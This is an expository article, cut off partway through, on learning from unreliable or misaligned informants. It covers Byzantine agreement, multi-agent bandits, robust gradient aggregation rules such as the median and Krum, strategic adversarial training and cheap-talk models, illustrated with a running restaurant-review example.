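# Learning from Agents Who May Mislead: Byzantine Robustness, Misaligned Informants and the Limits of Aggregation

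## What a learner receives from other agents, and how it can go wrong

Learning from other agents means choosing an action or fitting a model based partly on what others report. A diner reads reviews before booking a table. A search engine spreads its traffic over many machines, which share data on which advertisements draw clicks. A company that trains a model across thousands of computers combines the corrections each one sends. Some of the reports may be wrong, and the learner usually cannot tell which. Computer scientists took up this problem around 1980, when they were designing computers that had to keep working when some of their parts failed. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied their own versions of it.

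The *learner* is the agent that has to decide. An *informant* is any agent whose reports the learner uses, such as a customer, a worker machine, a person paid to label data, or another AI system. A *report* is whatever the informant sends.

A newcomer to a town with ten restaurants wants to eat well, but she knows none of the places and has only a page of reviews. Some are spam that a restaurant owner paid for. Others are mistaken, because the reviewer went once on a bad night or confused two places with similar names. Others come from people with different tastes, such as a lover of very hot food who recommends a kitchen the newcomer will hate. This last reviewer is honestly reporting her own preferences, as asked. The newcomer sees only the words, which can be the same in all three kinds of review and lead to the same bad dinner. The remedy, however, depends on whether a false lead came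 from malice or from a different goal. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) uses restaurant reviews as one of its two motivating cases and treats spam as a bad recommendation.

### The forms a report takes

The shortest report is a recommended action, such as "go to the Lantern". In the model of Vial and colleagues, informants send only the number of the option they currently think best, which takes four bits for ten restaurants. The learner can test such a recommendation by following it for one dinner.

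An informant can also send a numerical estimate of an option's quality. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023), each agent tells its neighbours how many times it has tried each option and the average reward it got. The count matters because an average over forty tries deserves more weight than an average over two. A dishonest informant can invent both numbers and send different ones to different neighbours.

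In machine learning, the report is often a gradient. A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The gradient gives the direction in which changing them would increase the model's error on some data, and how strongly, so the learner moves them the opposite way. If the restaurant guide were an app that predicts what each user will like, each phone could compute a gradient from its owner's visits and send only that, keeping the visits private.

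Finally, a preference label records which of two things the informant likes better. Developers of language models collect such labels on pairs of answers. Labels are harder to check than recommendations. If a reviewer writes that she prefers the Lantern to the Harbour, the newcomer cannot disprove it by visiting them, because the claim is about the reviewer.

### Learning by trial: bandits and regret

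Suppose the newcomer ignores the reviews and simply tries places. She then faces a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". There are K arms, here ten restaurants, each with an unknown average reward, and she chooses one arm at a time and sees only the reward of the arm she chose. The usual measure of her performance is *regret*, the reward she lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, write it for n plays as

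regret = n·μ\* − Σ μⱼ·E[Tⱼ(n)]

where μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, μⱼ that of arm j, and E[Tⱼ(n)] the expected number of times she plays arm j. Let the best restaurant give her a good meal eight times in ten and the other nine six times in ten. If she picks at random every evening, she loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 good meals per dinner, or 180 over a thousand dinners.

She could do better by returning to whichever place has the best average so far, but one bad evening at the best restaurant may then keep her away for good. She has to divide her evenings between going to the restaurant that looks best (exploiting) and learning more about the others (exploring). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a heuristic called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the learner acts as if the most favourable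 state of the world consistent with her data were true.

The *upper-confidence-bound* rule, or UCB, applies this idea to bandits. The learner adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, then plays the arm with the highest total. In UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analyse, the bonus is √(2 ln t / s), where t is the number of plays so far and s is the number of plays of that arm. Suppose a town has only two restaurants, and a diner has had 50 dinners at the Lantern, with an average reward of 0.7, and 5 at the Harbour, with an average of 0.6. The Lantern's bonus is 0.40, for a total of 1.10, and the Harbour's is 1.27, for a total of 1.87, so she goes to the Harbour. Its average is slightly lower, but she knows much less about it. Its bonus will shrink as she visits more, so the rule will eventually favour the Lantern if the Harbour really is worse.

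For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret of UCB1 after n plays is at most

8·Σ (ln n)/Δⱼ + (1 + π²/3)·Σ Δⱼ

where Δⱼ = μ\* − μⱼ is the gap between the best arm and arm j, and both sums run over the inferior arms. The proof turns on the size of the bonus. Once the learner has played an inferior arm 8 ln n/Δⱼ² times, its bonus is no more than half the gap. From then on the arm can win only if some average has strayed from the truth by more than its own bonus, and at play t the probability of any one such error is at most 1/t⁴. These probabilities add up to a constant however long she goes on, so nearly all the regret comes from the first, logarithmic batch of plays.

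Logarithmic growth is slow but unavoidable, and with ten restaurants it still means many dinners at inferior ones. Auer and colleagues cite a 1985 result of Lai and Robbins: under mild assumptions, the number of plays of an inferior arm must grow at least as fast as (ln n)/D, where n is the total number of plays and D measures how easily data distinguish that arm's rewards from the best arm's. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, D is about 0.105. At a thousand dinners, the formula gives about 66 visits to each of nine inferior restaurants, or about 600 in total, which is a good reason to read reviews. This estimate is rough because the formula holds only in the limit of long runs.

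When n honest agents face the same K arms and pass on their best finds, each has to explore only a fraction of the arms. The best algorithm Vial and colleagues found for fully cooperative agents reduces each agent's regret over T plays from order K·log T/Δ to order (K/n)·log T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two best arms. When they added a single malicious agent, the guarantee fell back to what each agent could achieve alone, because the honest agents trusted every recommendation and the malicious one could send them to try every bad arm in turn.

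### A server and its workers

Work on distributed machine learning uses a different standard picture. A central server holds the model, and n workers, up to f of them bad, hold data and compute. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe it in rounds. In round t the server sends the current parameters xₜ to every worker. Each good worker estimates the gradient from a random sample of data and returns it as a vector Vᵢ. A bad worker returns any vector it likes, and if it returns nothing the server fills in zero. The server then combines the vectors with some function F and takes a step of size γₜ:

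xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ·F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

The server in this model is reliable. The bad workers know the function F, the vectors of all the other workers, and one another's plans.

A single bad worker can ruin the average, which is the obvious choice for F. Suppose ten workers each report one number. Nine send +1, and the tenth wants the average to be −5, so it sends −59, giving (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard and colleagues prove more generally that a single bad worker can make a weighted sum equal any vector it chooses, provided every worker has a non-zero weight. A learner therefore needs a rule that is not a weighted sum, such as a median.

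The count f includes more than saboteurs. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and biases in how the data reached the workers. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, poisoned data, and malicious players who control part of the network. Ideally, the server would find the model that best fits every worker's data, but it may never learn what data a bad worker holds, if any. Allouah and colleagues therefore set the goal as the model that minimises the average error of the honest workers, although the server does not know which workers are honest.

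### The Byzantine generals

Researchers call an agent *Byzantine* when they assume nothing about its behaviour, so it may lie arbitrarily, know everything and collude. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Leslie Lamport later recalled that the main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem this new name. He thought the dining philosophers problem had received more attention than it deserved because it came with a story, and he wanted a story for a problem he considered more important. He chose a story about generals, some of them traitors. The generals were Albanian at first, because he expected that hardly any Albanians would be around to object, until his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania.

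In the story, divisions of an army surround a city, and their generals can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The generals stand for processors that must act on the same input even when the component supplying it is faulty and gives them different values. Messages are "oral" if the sender wholly controls their content and nobody can prove afterwards what he said. Lamport and colleagues show that with oral messages the generals can succeed only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal, so withstanding m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals.

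The smallest impossible case has three generals and one traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2, the traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, since a loyal commander told him to. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on what he heard. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning with the lieutenants' roles exchanged, Lieutenant 2, who heard "retreat" from the commander, must retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

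Larger groups reduce to this case. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each play the parts of m of them. A single traitor among the three would control only m parts, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn that they had seen "proofs" of false results in this area as plausible as their three-general sketch, and they refer the reader to a rigorous proof elsewhere. They also show that the same bound holds for approximate agreement, where the generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

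With a fourth general, the lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and take the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants end up with the same three values and so reach the same decision. Unforgeable signatures remove the bound, because two contradictory orders signed by the commander prove that he is the traitor.

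### One listener or many

The one-third bound applies when agents must agree with one another without signatures. A newcomer reading a public page of reviews doesn't have to reach such an agreement. All the reports reach one reader, so no reviewer can gain by telling different people different things. The same is true of workers who report to a server that everyone trusts, where the limit is one half. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, show that the estimation problem has no solution when f ≥ n/2.

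An example with ten reviews shows why. Five say the Lantern serves a good meal eight times in ten, and five say three times in ten. The newcomer can't tell which five are honest, so any figure she chooses is off by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. If the quantity has no upper limit, false reports can be arbitrarily far from the truth. With at most four liars among the ten, she can take the median, which always falls between two honest reports. One half is the classical *breakdown point*, the share of bad reports at which no useful guarantee remains, and Allouah and colleagues prove that it is lower when honest workers hold different data.

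Without a trusted server, the stricter bound applies again. Liu and colleagues note that agents connected only to one another can imitate a server-based method if f < n/3, using a broadcast procedure derived from the generals' problem. Both limits can apply in one system. In *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), several copies of the server replace the single trusted one. The system needs at least 3f + 1 servers to withstand f bad servers, but only 2f + 1 workers to withstand f bad workers. One set-up in the paper has four servers, one of them bad, and seven workers, three of them bad.

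### What the learner has to settle

These models assume the worst about bad agents for practical reasons. Liu (2021) observes in *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* that results that assume nothing about faulty agents apply very broadly, and that the trusted parts of a system often cannot predict what the faulty parts will do. The learner still has to decide whom to believe, how to combine the reports, and what it can be sure of.

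Deciding whom to believe is itself an exploration problem. An honest diner who has been to three restaurants may recommend a poor one by bad luck. A newcomer who immediately stops listening to her loses a useful informant, but will follow the spam if they never stop listening to anybody. Many methods for combining reports also need an upper limit on the number of bad informants, which a page of reviews does not provide. Zhu and colleagues assume that every agent knows this limit, and they call the assumption a possible weakness of their work.

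*Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026) states a principle that applies to both the generals and the ten reviews: a receiver can reliably recover only what stays the same under every explanation it cannot distinguish from the truth. Suppose the newcomer somehow knows that at most three of the ten reviews are false, and eight of the ten praise the Lantern. She can be sure that at least five honest reviewers liked it, whoever the liars are. But she cannot tell whether the two dissenters are among the liars, or whether the honest reviewers who liked it share her tastes.

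## Malice, self-interest and a different goal

Suppose a review sends the newcomer to the Lantern, where she will enjoy six dinners in ten, instead of the Harbour, where she would enjoy eight. The reviewer may have confused two restaurants, want her to eat badly, own the Lantern, or love very hot food. In every case she loses an average of 0.2 good meals an evening, but the cases differ in what he will write next and what she can still learn from him.

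### Four kinds of informant

Let L(a, θ) be what the learner gains from action a when the facts are θ, and let S(a, θ) be what the informant gains from it.

- A *faulty* informant sends something other than the honest answer, for reasons unconnected with what the learner will do about it.
- A *hostile* informant sends whatever leaves the learner worst off, so S = −L.
- A *strategic* informant sends whatever leads the learner to the action that the informant likes best, where S is neither L nor −L.
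- A *sincere informant with a different good* gives the honest answer. Asked which action is good, it names the one that maximises S, while the learner wanted the one that maximises L.

If the informants knew that nobody would act on their reports, the diner who confused two restaurants and the lover of hot food would still write the reviews they wrote, but the owner and the enemy would have no reason to lie. The enemy would tell a lie that spoiled the newcomer's evening without bringing the Lantern any customers, while the owner wouldn't bother. The newcomer can get a useful answer from the lover of hot food by asking a better question, such as how hot the food is, but the confused diner would still be describing the wrong restaurant.

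Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the owner of the Harbour pays for a review that calls the Lantern dirty. He is strategic, though his lie looks malicious, because he only wants the newcomer's custom. The lie happens to send her to the restaurant she would like better. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) describes a similar case in image recognition, in which a seller doctors a photograph so that an online market's software will rate her goods more highly. If the software had rated them too low, the doctored photograph may correct the mistake. A hostile informant would never help in this way on purpose.

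A reviewer who copies other people's scores without visiting wants to save effort, but she doesn't care where the newcomer eats, so she is faulty by the definitions above. If the reviewer who loves hot food adds a star to keep his favourite restaurant in business, he has become strategic, even though his tastes haven't changed.

A strategic agent does not always mislead. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys research on people who adapt to the rule that judges them. Researchers usually model such a person as weighing the value of a favourable decision against the cost of changing what the learner sees. One student may switch schools to improve her class rank, and another may study harder to reach the admission threshold. Both are responding to the rule, but the one who studies also becomes a better candidate.

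How much the learner can learn depends on which of the four kinds of informant she has. If a faulty informant's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many reports. A sincere informant may be as useful as one who shares her tastes, once she knows how his differ. She can expect to gain nothing from a hostile informant, since he can write at random, but she can avoid being harmed by ignoring him. A strategic informant with a known motive falls in between, and economists have worked out how much he can tell her.

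### The case for treating them all as Byzantine

A learner who can't tell these informants apart might treat them all as Byzantine. A Byzantine agent may send anything, including whatever a misaligned agent would send. So if a rule's guarantee holds for every behaviour of up to f Byzantine agents, it also holds when those agents are malicious, self-interested or pursuing a different goal.

This argument is valid. It is also practical, because a learner who relies on it never has to guess informants' motives, and informants gain nothing by disguising them. But she gets only the guarantee the rule already had, under the same conditions.

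One condition is that bad reports are a minority. A learner can often hope that saboteurs and broken machines are few, but most of the people she can ask may want something different from what she wants. If six of the ten reviewers love hot food and she counts them all as Byzantine, f is six, and no rule can protect her.

She could count the six as honest, which they are. Suppose they give the Lantern 9 out of 10, and the other four, who share her tastes, give it 3. Nobody has lied, so f is zero and the guarantee holds in full. The median is 9. She goes to the Lantern and has a dinner that she would score 3. Fitting the honest workers on average, the goal in the server model, suits a company that wants one model for all of them, but not a learner who resembles only some of them. (Disagreement among honest agents also lowers the number of bad ones that a rule can withstand, as a later section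 explains.)

So relabelling the people who love hot food doesn't help her. If they count as bad, there are too many of them for the rule to work, and if they count as honest, the rule is meant to choose the dinner they want.

Another objection is that a rule that has to survive every possible lie must ignore information that a rule fitted to the likely lies could use. If the owner of the Lantern always adds exactly one star to his own restaurant's score, the newcomer could subtract it, but a plain median doesn't correct for it. The loss varies from problem to problem, and Ehrenberg and colleagues measured it for image recognition.

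### Training against likely motives

The learner in the experiments is a classifier, which assigns each image to one of K classes. The "report" is the image, and an opponent may alter every pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range. There is only one informant at a time and no majority to consult, so the experiments bear on the objection about what a learner loses by being cautious, but not on the other two.

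The standard defence is *adversarial training*, which assumes that the opponent gains from any mistake. Ehrenberg and colleagues instead describe the opponent by a table of K × K numbers, where u(y, y′) is what he gains if the classifier takes an image of class y for class y′. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic, for example, gains more from some confusions than from others. The learner may not know the table, so she draws up an *incentive uncertainty set* U, which contains every table she considers plausible. *Strategic training* then looks for the classifier f that minimises

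max over u in U of E[ loss(y, f(x + δᵤ)) ]

where x is an image, y is its true class and δᵤ is the alteration that an opponent with table u would choose.

If U contains only an opponent who has nothing to gain, this is ordinary training. If U contains every table with entries between 0 and 1, this is adversarial training, because an opponent who gains the maximum from every mistake is at least as dangerous as any other. An adversary is therefore a particular strategic opponent, and adversarial training assumes the worst about the opponent's motives.

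During training, the program lists the wrong classes the opponent wants for each image. It searches for the small alteration that makes the classifier most confident in one of them, then trains the classifier to label the altered image correctly. If the set U is large, this could mean trying many tables, but some sets allow a shortcut. For example, U might contain all the opponents who gain only from confusing animals with other animals, or vehicles with other vehicles. An opponent who gains from every such confusion is at least as dangerous as any of them, so training against him alone covers the whole set.

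Ehrenberg and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet18, a widely used image-recognition network, classified correctly. "Within kind" means that the opponent wants, for example, a dog classified as a cat, and "across kinds" means that he wants it classified as a truck.

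| Trained against | Unaltered images | Within-kind opponent | Across-kind opponent | Full adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Within-kind opponents | 78.9 | 52.5 | – | 40.7 |
| Across-kind opponents | 85.1 | – | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Full adversary | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 points, but some defence is necessary because the undefended network gets almost nothing right under attack. Correctly assuming that opponents want confusions across kinds raises accuracy by 6.0 points against them and by 5.3 on unaltered images. Correctly assuming that they want confusions within a kind helps less, adding 2.9 points against them and nothing on unaltered images. Ehrenberg and colleagues observe that full adversaries mostly choose look-alikes anyway, so this second assumption rules out little of what they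 would do.

The gain also shrinks when the set includes nearly every possible confusion. In CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes in 20 categories, about 95% of the possible confusions cross categories. ResNet18 scored 26.2 against across-category opponents after strategic training against them, and 25.6 after adversarial training. With another network, VGG, strategic training did very slightly worse than adversarial training. Tuning affects the gain too. On a set of road signs, ResNet18 scored 64.9 against within-kind opponents after strategic training and 55.4 after adversarial training. But the two methods used different batch sizes (the number of images per training step), because each worked well only at its own. At the batch size used for adversarial training, strategic training scored 57.0.

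A learner who assumes the wrong incentives can end up less robust than one who trains against a full adversary. The most precise assumption specifies one target the opponent wants for each class, such as "dogs into cats". On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, training on the correct assumption raised accuracy against that opponent from 50.5% to 76.4%. Against a full adversary, however, the same networks scored 8.0%, compared with 21.8% after adversarial training. An opponent who knows the learner's assumptions can choose attacks she did not train against. On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained against across-kind confusions was 23.8% accurate when the attacker switched to within-kind confusions, about half the 46.4% accuracy of an adversarially trained network.

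A learner can hedge by training against her best guess part of the time and against random other opponents the rest of the time. This reduced the losses from a wrong guess, but adversarial training still did better against the worst single-target opponent she had failed to foresee. The hedge worked much better when she guessed the right kind of goal but got the details wrong. In one test, she correctly assumed that the opponent wanted across-kind confusions but was wrong about which ones. Strategic training slightly outperformed adversarial training in that test when about 70% of the training was spread over other opponents.

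The learner may also be able to infer motives from past attacks. In another test, Ehrenberg and colleagues recovered every entry of the opponent's table when they could see exactly how he had altered the images. When they could see only how an adversarially trained network had classified the images, they recovered between 77% and 90% of the entries.

These results support the objection that worst-case assumptions can hurt performance, though the gains from relaxing them were often modest, and a wrong guess about motives could lose more than a right one gained. A learner with little evidence about motives therefore has good reason to keep assuming the worst case.

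### What a biased informant can credibly say

Podimata notes that most research on strategic agents assumes that the learner knows what the agents value and what they lose by misreporting. On a page of reviews, reviewers lose nothing by misreporting, and the newcomer can't demand proof. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the founding model, in which a better-informed sender (here, the informant) sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both.

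Let θ be the share of dinners that the newcomer should ideally eat at the Lantern. The owner knows θ, but the newcomer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She chooses a share y, and her loss is (y − θ)². The owner wants her to come slightly more often than is good for her, so his loss is (y − θ − b)², where b is his bias. Both of them know b.

He can't state θ and expect her to believe it. If she believed every figure, he would add b, and if she subtracted b to correct for this, he would add 2b. But he can credibly tell her which of several intervals contains θ, provided the intervals have the right lengths.

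Let the cuts between intervals be 0 = a₀ < a₁ < … < a_N = 1. When the owner names the interval from aᵢ₋₁ to aᵢ, her best choice is its midpoint, (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2. Now take an owner whose θ lies exactly on the cut aᵢ. He must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it, because if he preferred the upper one, so would an owner just below the cut, who would then lie. His ideal share, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

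aᵢ + b = ½·[(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ, the N lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

If b = 0.05, then 2bN(N − 1) is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the owner can use at most three. Then ℓ = (1 − 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.133, and the intervals have lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, with cuts at about 0.133 and 0.467. He can say "come rarely", "come sometimes" or "come often", and she chooses 0.067, 0.300 or 0.733.

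For example, an owner with θ = 0.10 has no reason to exaggerate. He would like the newcomer to choose 0.15. If he says "come rarely", she chooses 0.067, which is 0.083 too low. His smallest possible exaggeration, "come sometimes", leads her to choose 0.300, which is 0.15 too high. The intervals are shorter at the low end, so the newcomer learns most precisely from advice that goes against the owner's interest.

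Without any advice she would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. With the three messages she loses about 0.016. The owner is her only informant, so treating him as Byzantine would have meant ignoring him and giving up four-fifths of the value of perfect information. The bias also hurts the owner, whose average loss is about 0.018 but would be 0.0025 if he could commit to telling the truth.

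Two messages require 4b < 1. At b = 1/4 the lower interval has zero length, so at that bias or above he can't say anything credible. Yet an owner with a bias of 1/4 isn't hostile. If θ is 0.2, he would like her to choose 0.45, and both of them would much rather she chose 0.3 than 0.9. Despite this agreement, she can't believe anything he says, because some owners would misuse any message she believed.

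Crawford and Sobel prove under standard assumptions that every equilibrium of the model has the interval pattern, even without squared losses or an evenly spread θ. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. Under further assumptions, both sides do best on average in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and the learner does better as their preferences grow closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

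The owner can convey at most three messages, and he may convey fewer. By the theorem as given in lecture slides from Columbia University, there is an equilibrium for every number of intervals up to the maximum. With only one interval, the owner tells the newcomer nothing useful, and the newcomer is right to ignore him.

### Asking a second informant

Suppose the Lantern's cook also knows θ and also wants the newcomer to come more often. She asks the owner and the cook at the same moment and acts on the lower figure. If the cook tells the truth, the owner can change the outcome only by lowering her share below θ, which he likes less than θ. So he may as well tell the truth. The same reasoning applies to the cook. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that two perfectly informed informants with biases in the same direction can always reveal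 everything in equilibrium, however large the biases are.

This depends on the two men answering separately. If the owner speaks first and exaggerates a little, the cook can repeat the figure and both of them gain. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study experts who speak in turn, and find that a second expert never helps if biased in the same direction as the first, but always helps if biased in the opposite direction. The newcomer's rule would also fail if the owner and the cook agreed privately on what to say. An equilibrium rules out gains only from lying on one's own, whereas the Byzantine model allows for liars who collude.

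Now suppose the second informant is the owner of the Harbour, who wants the newcomer's share of dinners at the Lantern to be 0.05 lower than is best for her. The Lantern's owner says 0.60 and the Harbour's says 0.50. If the newcomer splits the difference at 0.55, she gives whichever owner lied the share they wanted. The Lantern's owner wants 0.55 if the truth is 0.50, and the Harbour's owner wants 0.55 if the truth is 0.60. To keep both honest, she must respond to this disagreement with a share that neither would have lied to get, which here means any share outside the range from 0.50 to 0.60.

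Whether such a share exists depends on the biases. If the owners have biases of b₁ and b₂ in opposite directions, she has to avoid a stretch of length 2b₁ above the Harbour's figure and one of length 2b₂ below the Lantern's. If b₁ + b₂ is at most 1/2, these stretches can't cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and full revelation is possible. For example, if each bias is 0.2, either owner alone could send only two messages, but together they can reveal θ exactly. If each bias is 0.3, and the Lantern's owner says 0.55 and the Harbour's says 0.45, the stretches run from 0.45 to 1.05 and from −0.05 to 0.55, so every share she could choose would reward one of the two possible lies.

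*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when there are several informants and several issues, full revelation is possible in almost every case, however strong the conflict of interest. The learner asks each informant only about matters on which the two of them agree. Ambrus and Takahashi illustrate this with a policymaker who divides a budget among education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst too much for the military, but neither is biased about healthcare. The policymaker lets the right-wing analyst's report settle education and the left-wing analyst's report settle the military, and gives healthcare the rest, so neither analyst can increase the item he or she favours.

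But this works only if spending can be negative. Suppose that out of 100 the right amounts are 60 for education, 30 for the military and 10 for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst says 80 for education, the two reports add up to 110. If the policymaker responds by cutting education heavily, the analyst may end up with more for the military. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when the possible states form a bounded set, full revelation is possible with arbitrarily large biases only if the biases point in similar directions. Roughly, this means that some possible outcome is the worst for both informants, so the learner can threaten them with it if their reports conflict. If the set has a smooth edge, the directions must be exactly the same.

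These threats are a weak point even where they exist. Suppose the two restaurant owners again have biases of 0.05 and report 0.51 and 0.50. To keep them honest, the newcomer would have to choose 0.60 or more, or 0.41 or less, over a disagreement of one percentage point. In the model she never has to do this, because both owners know θ exactly and tell the truth, so the definition of equilibrium lets her believe anything after conflicting reports. But real informants disagree slightly all the time because they remember or measure differently. Ambrus and Takahashi examine a continuity condition that rules out such jumps in her choice after nearly equal reports. For a two-dimensional set of states with a smooth edge, and biases that don't point the same way, no fully revealing equilibrium satisfies this condition, however small the biases are.

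Later work examines errors in what the informants observe. Ambrus and Lu (2014), in *Almost fully revealing cheap talk with imperfectly informed senders*, find that nearly full revelation can survive small errors if the range of possible states is large enough. Lu (2017) considers only equilibria that hold up under a broad class of beliefs about the errors. Full revelation is then impossible even when the range is large. The informants name intervals, as a single informant does, and the learner does best to consult people with small biases in opposite directions. This is probably the safer advice for the newcomer, because she is unlikely to know exactly how other people's memories fail.

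The learner is also unlikely to know anyone's bias exactly, but this need not prevent full revelation. *Revelation in multisender cheap talk* (2019) shows that when the available policies are limited and a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one that is robust to uncertainty about the biases.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested Battaglini's idea on people in a laboratory. Two senders advised a receiver on two issues, each with two possible answers. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one, and the size of the gain depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given issue and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

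## Combining reports so that a few bad ones do little harm

Seven people tell the newcomer what share of dinners at the Lantern are good. Five honest diners report 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62, and two false reviewers each report 100. The mean is 29. The median, the fourth-largest figure, is 0.61. A *trimmed mean*, which here drops the two highest and two lowest figures and averages the other three, is also 0.61. If the newcomer knew who was honest, she would take the mean of the five honest reports, which is 0.60.

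She might have spotted the 100s, but two reports of 0.70 would be harder to spot, and they would raise the mean to 0.63. The median and the trimmed mean would still be 0.61. When fewer than half the reports are bad, the median lies between two honest ones. *Giskard* (2026), which describes a scheme for combining reports privately, proves that if f of n reports are bad, these are honest reports number ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 − f and ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, counting from the lowest, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In the example they are the second and the fourth, so the two liars cannot move the median outside the range 0.59 to 0.61.

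### Rules for gradients

A gradient contains one number for each of the model's d parameters, so the server has to combine n lists of d numbers. The simplest approach treats each position in the list, or coordinate, separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the n numbers in each position. The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* drops the f largest and f smallest numbers in each position and averages the remaining n − 2f. The result may resemble none of the reports. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), so a server that uses it may never adjust a parameter that matters only to a minority of workers.

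The *geometric median* treats each report as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. With one coordinate, it is the ordinary median. Each report in effect pulls on the result equally hard at any distance, so a liar gains little by making a report more extreme. Informants who know the rule can still benefit from slightly distorting their reports, as a later section explains.

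*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, adds up the squared distances from each report to its n − f nearest reports, counting the report itself, and returns the report with the smallest total. Among the seven restaurant reports, 0.60 has a total of 0.001. A report of 100 has a total of about 30,000, because three of its five nearest reports are honest ones. *MultiKrum* averages the m reports with the smallest totals, so its result is less noisy than a single report.

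*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, or NNM, is a step the server takes before applying one of the other rules. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues designed it in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) for workers whose data differ. It replaces every report with the average of its n − f nearest reports, including itself. In the example, each honest figure becomes the average of the five honest figures, 0.60, and each 100 becomes about 40. The median of the new figures is exactly 0.60.

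The coordinate-wise median takes on the order of dn operations, and the trimmed mean takes on the order of dn·log n because it sorts the numbers. Krum, MultiKrum and NNM compare every pair of reports, which takes on the order of dn² operations. The geometric median has no closed-form solution, but the server can approximate it to accuracy ε in about dn + d/ε² operations.

All these rules become easier to mislead as d grows. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest reports vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate. These deviations add up, so two honest reports are typically about 14 apart. If a liar sends the honest average with 10 added to one coordinate, his report is also about 14 from each honest one. Krum uses only distances, so it may well choose his report, even though one coordinate is off by a thousand standard deviations.

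A coordinate-wise rule would discard that 10 as an extreme value. But if the liars can bias every coordinate by 0.005, which is half a standard deviation, the result moves a distance of 5. With eight honest reports and two liars, the geometric median can move by about 2.4, and the liars can concentrate the whole error in one coordinate. Statisticians have better estimators for high dimensions, but Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, point out that the computation these require grows with the square of d. They add that it is unclear whether better estimates of the average would produce better models.

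### Measuring robustness

To compare the rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues define a single number. A rule F is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for any n reports x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄ₛ‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄ₛ‖²

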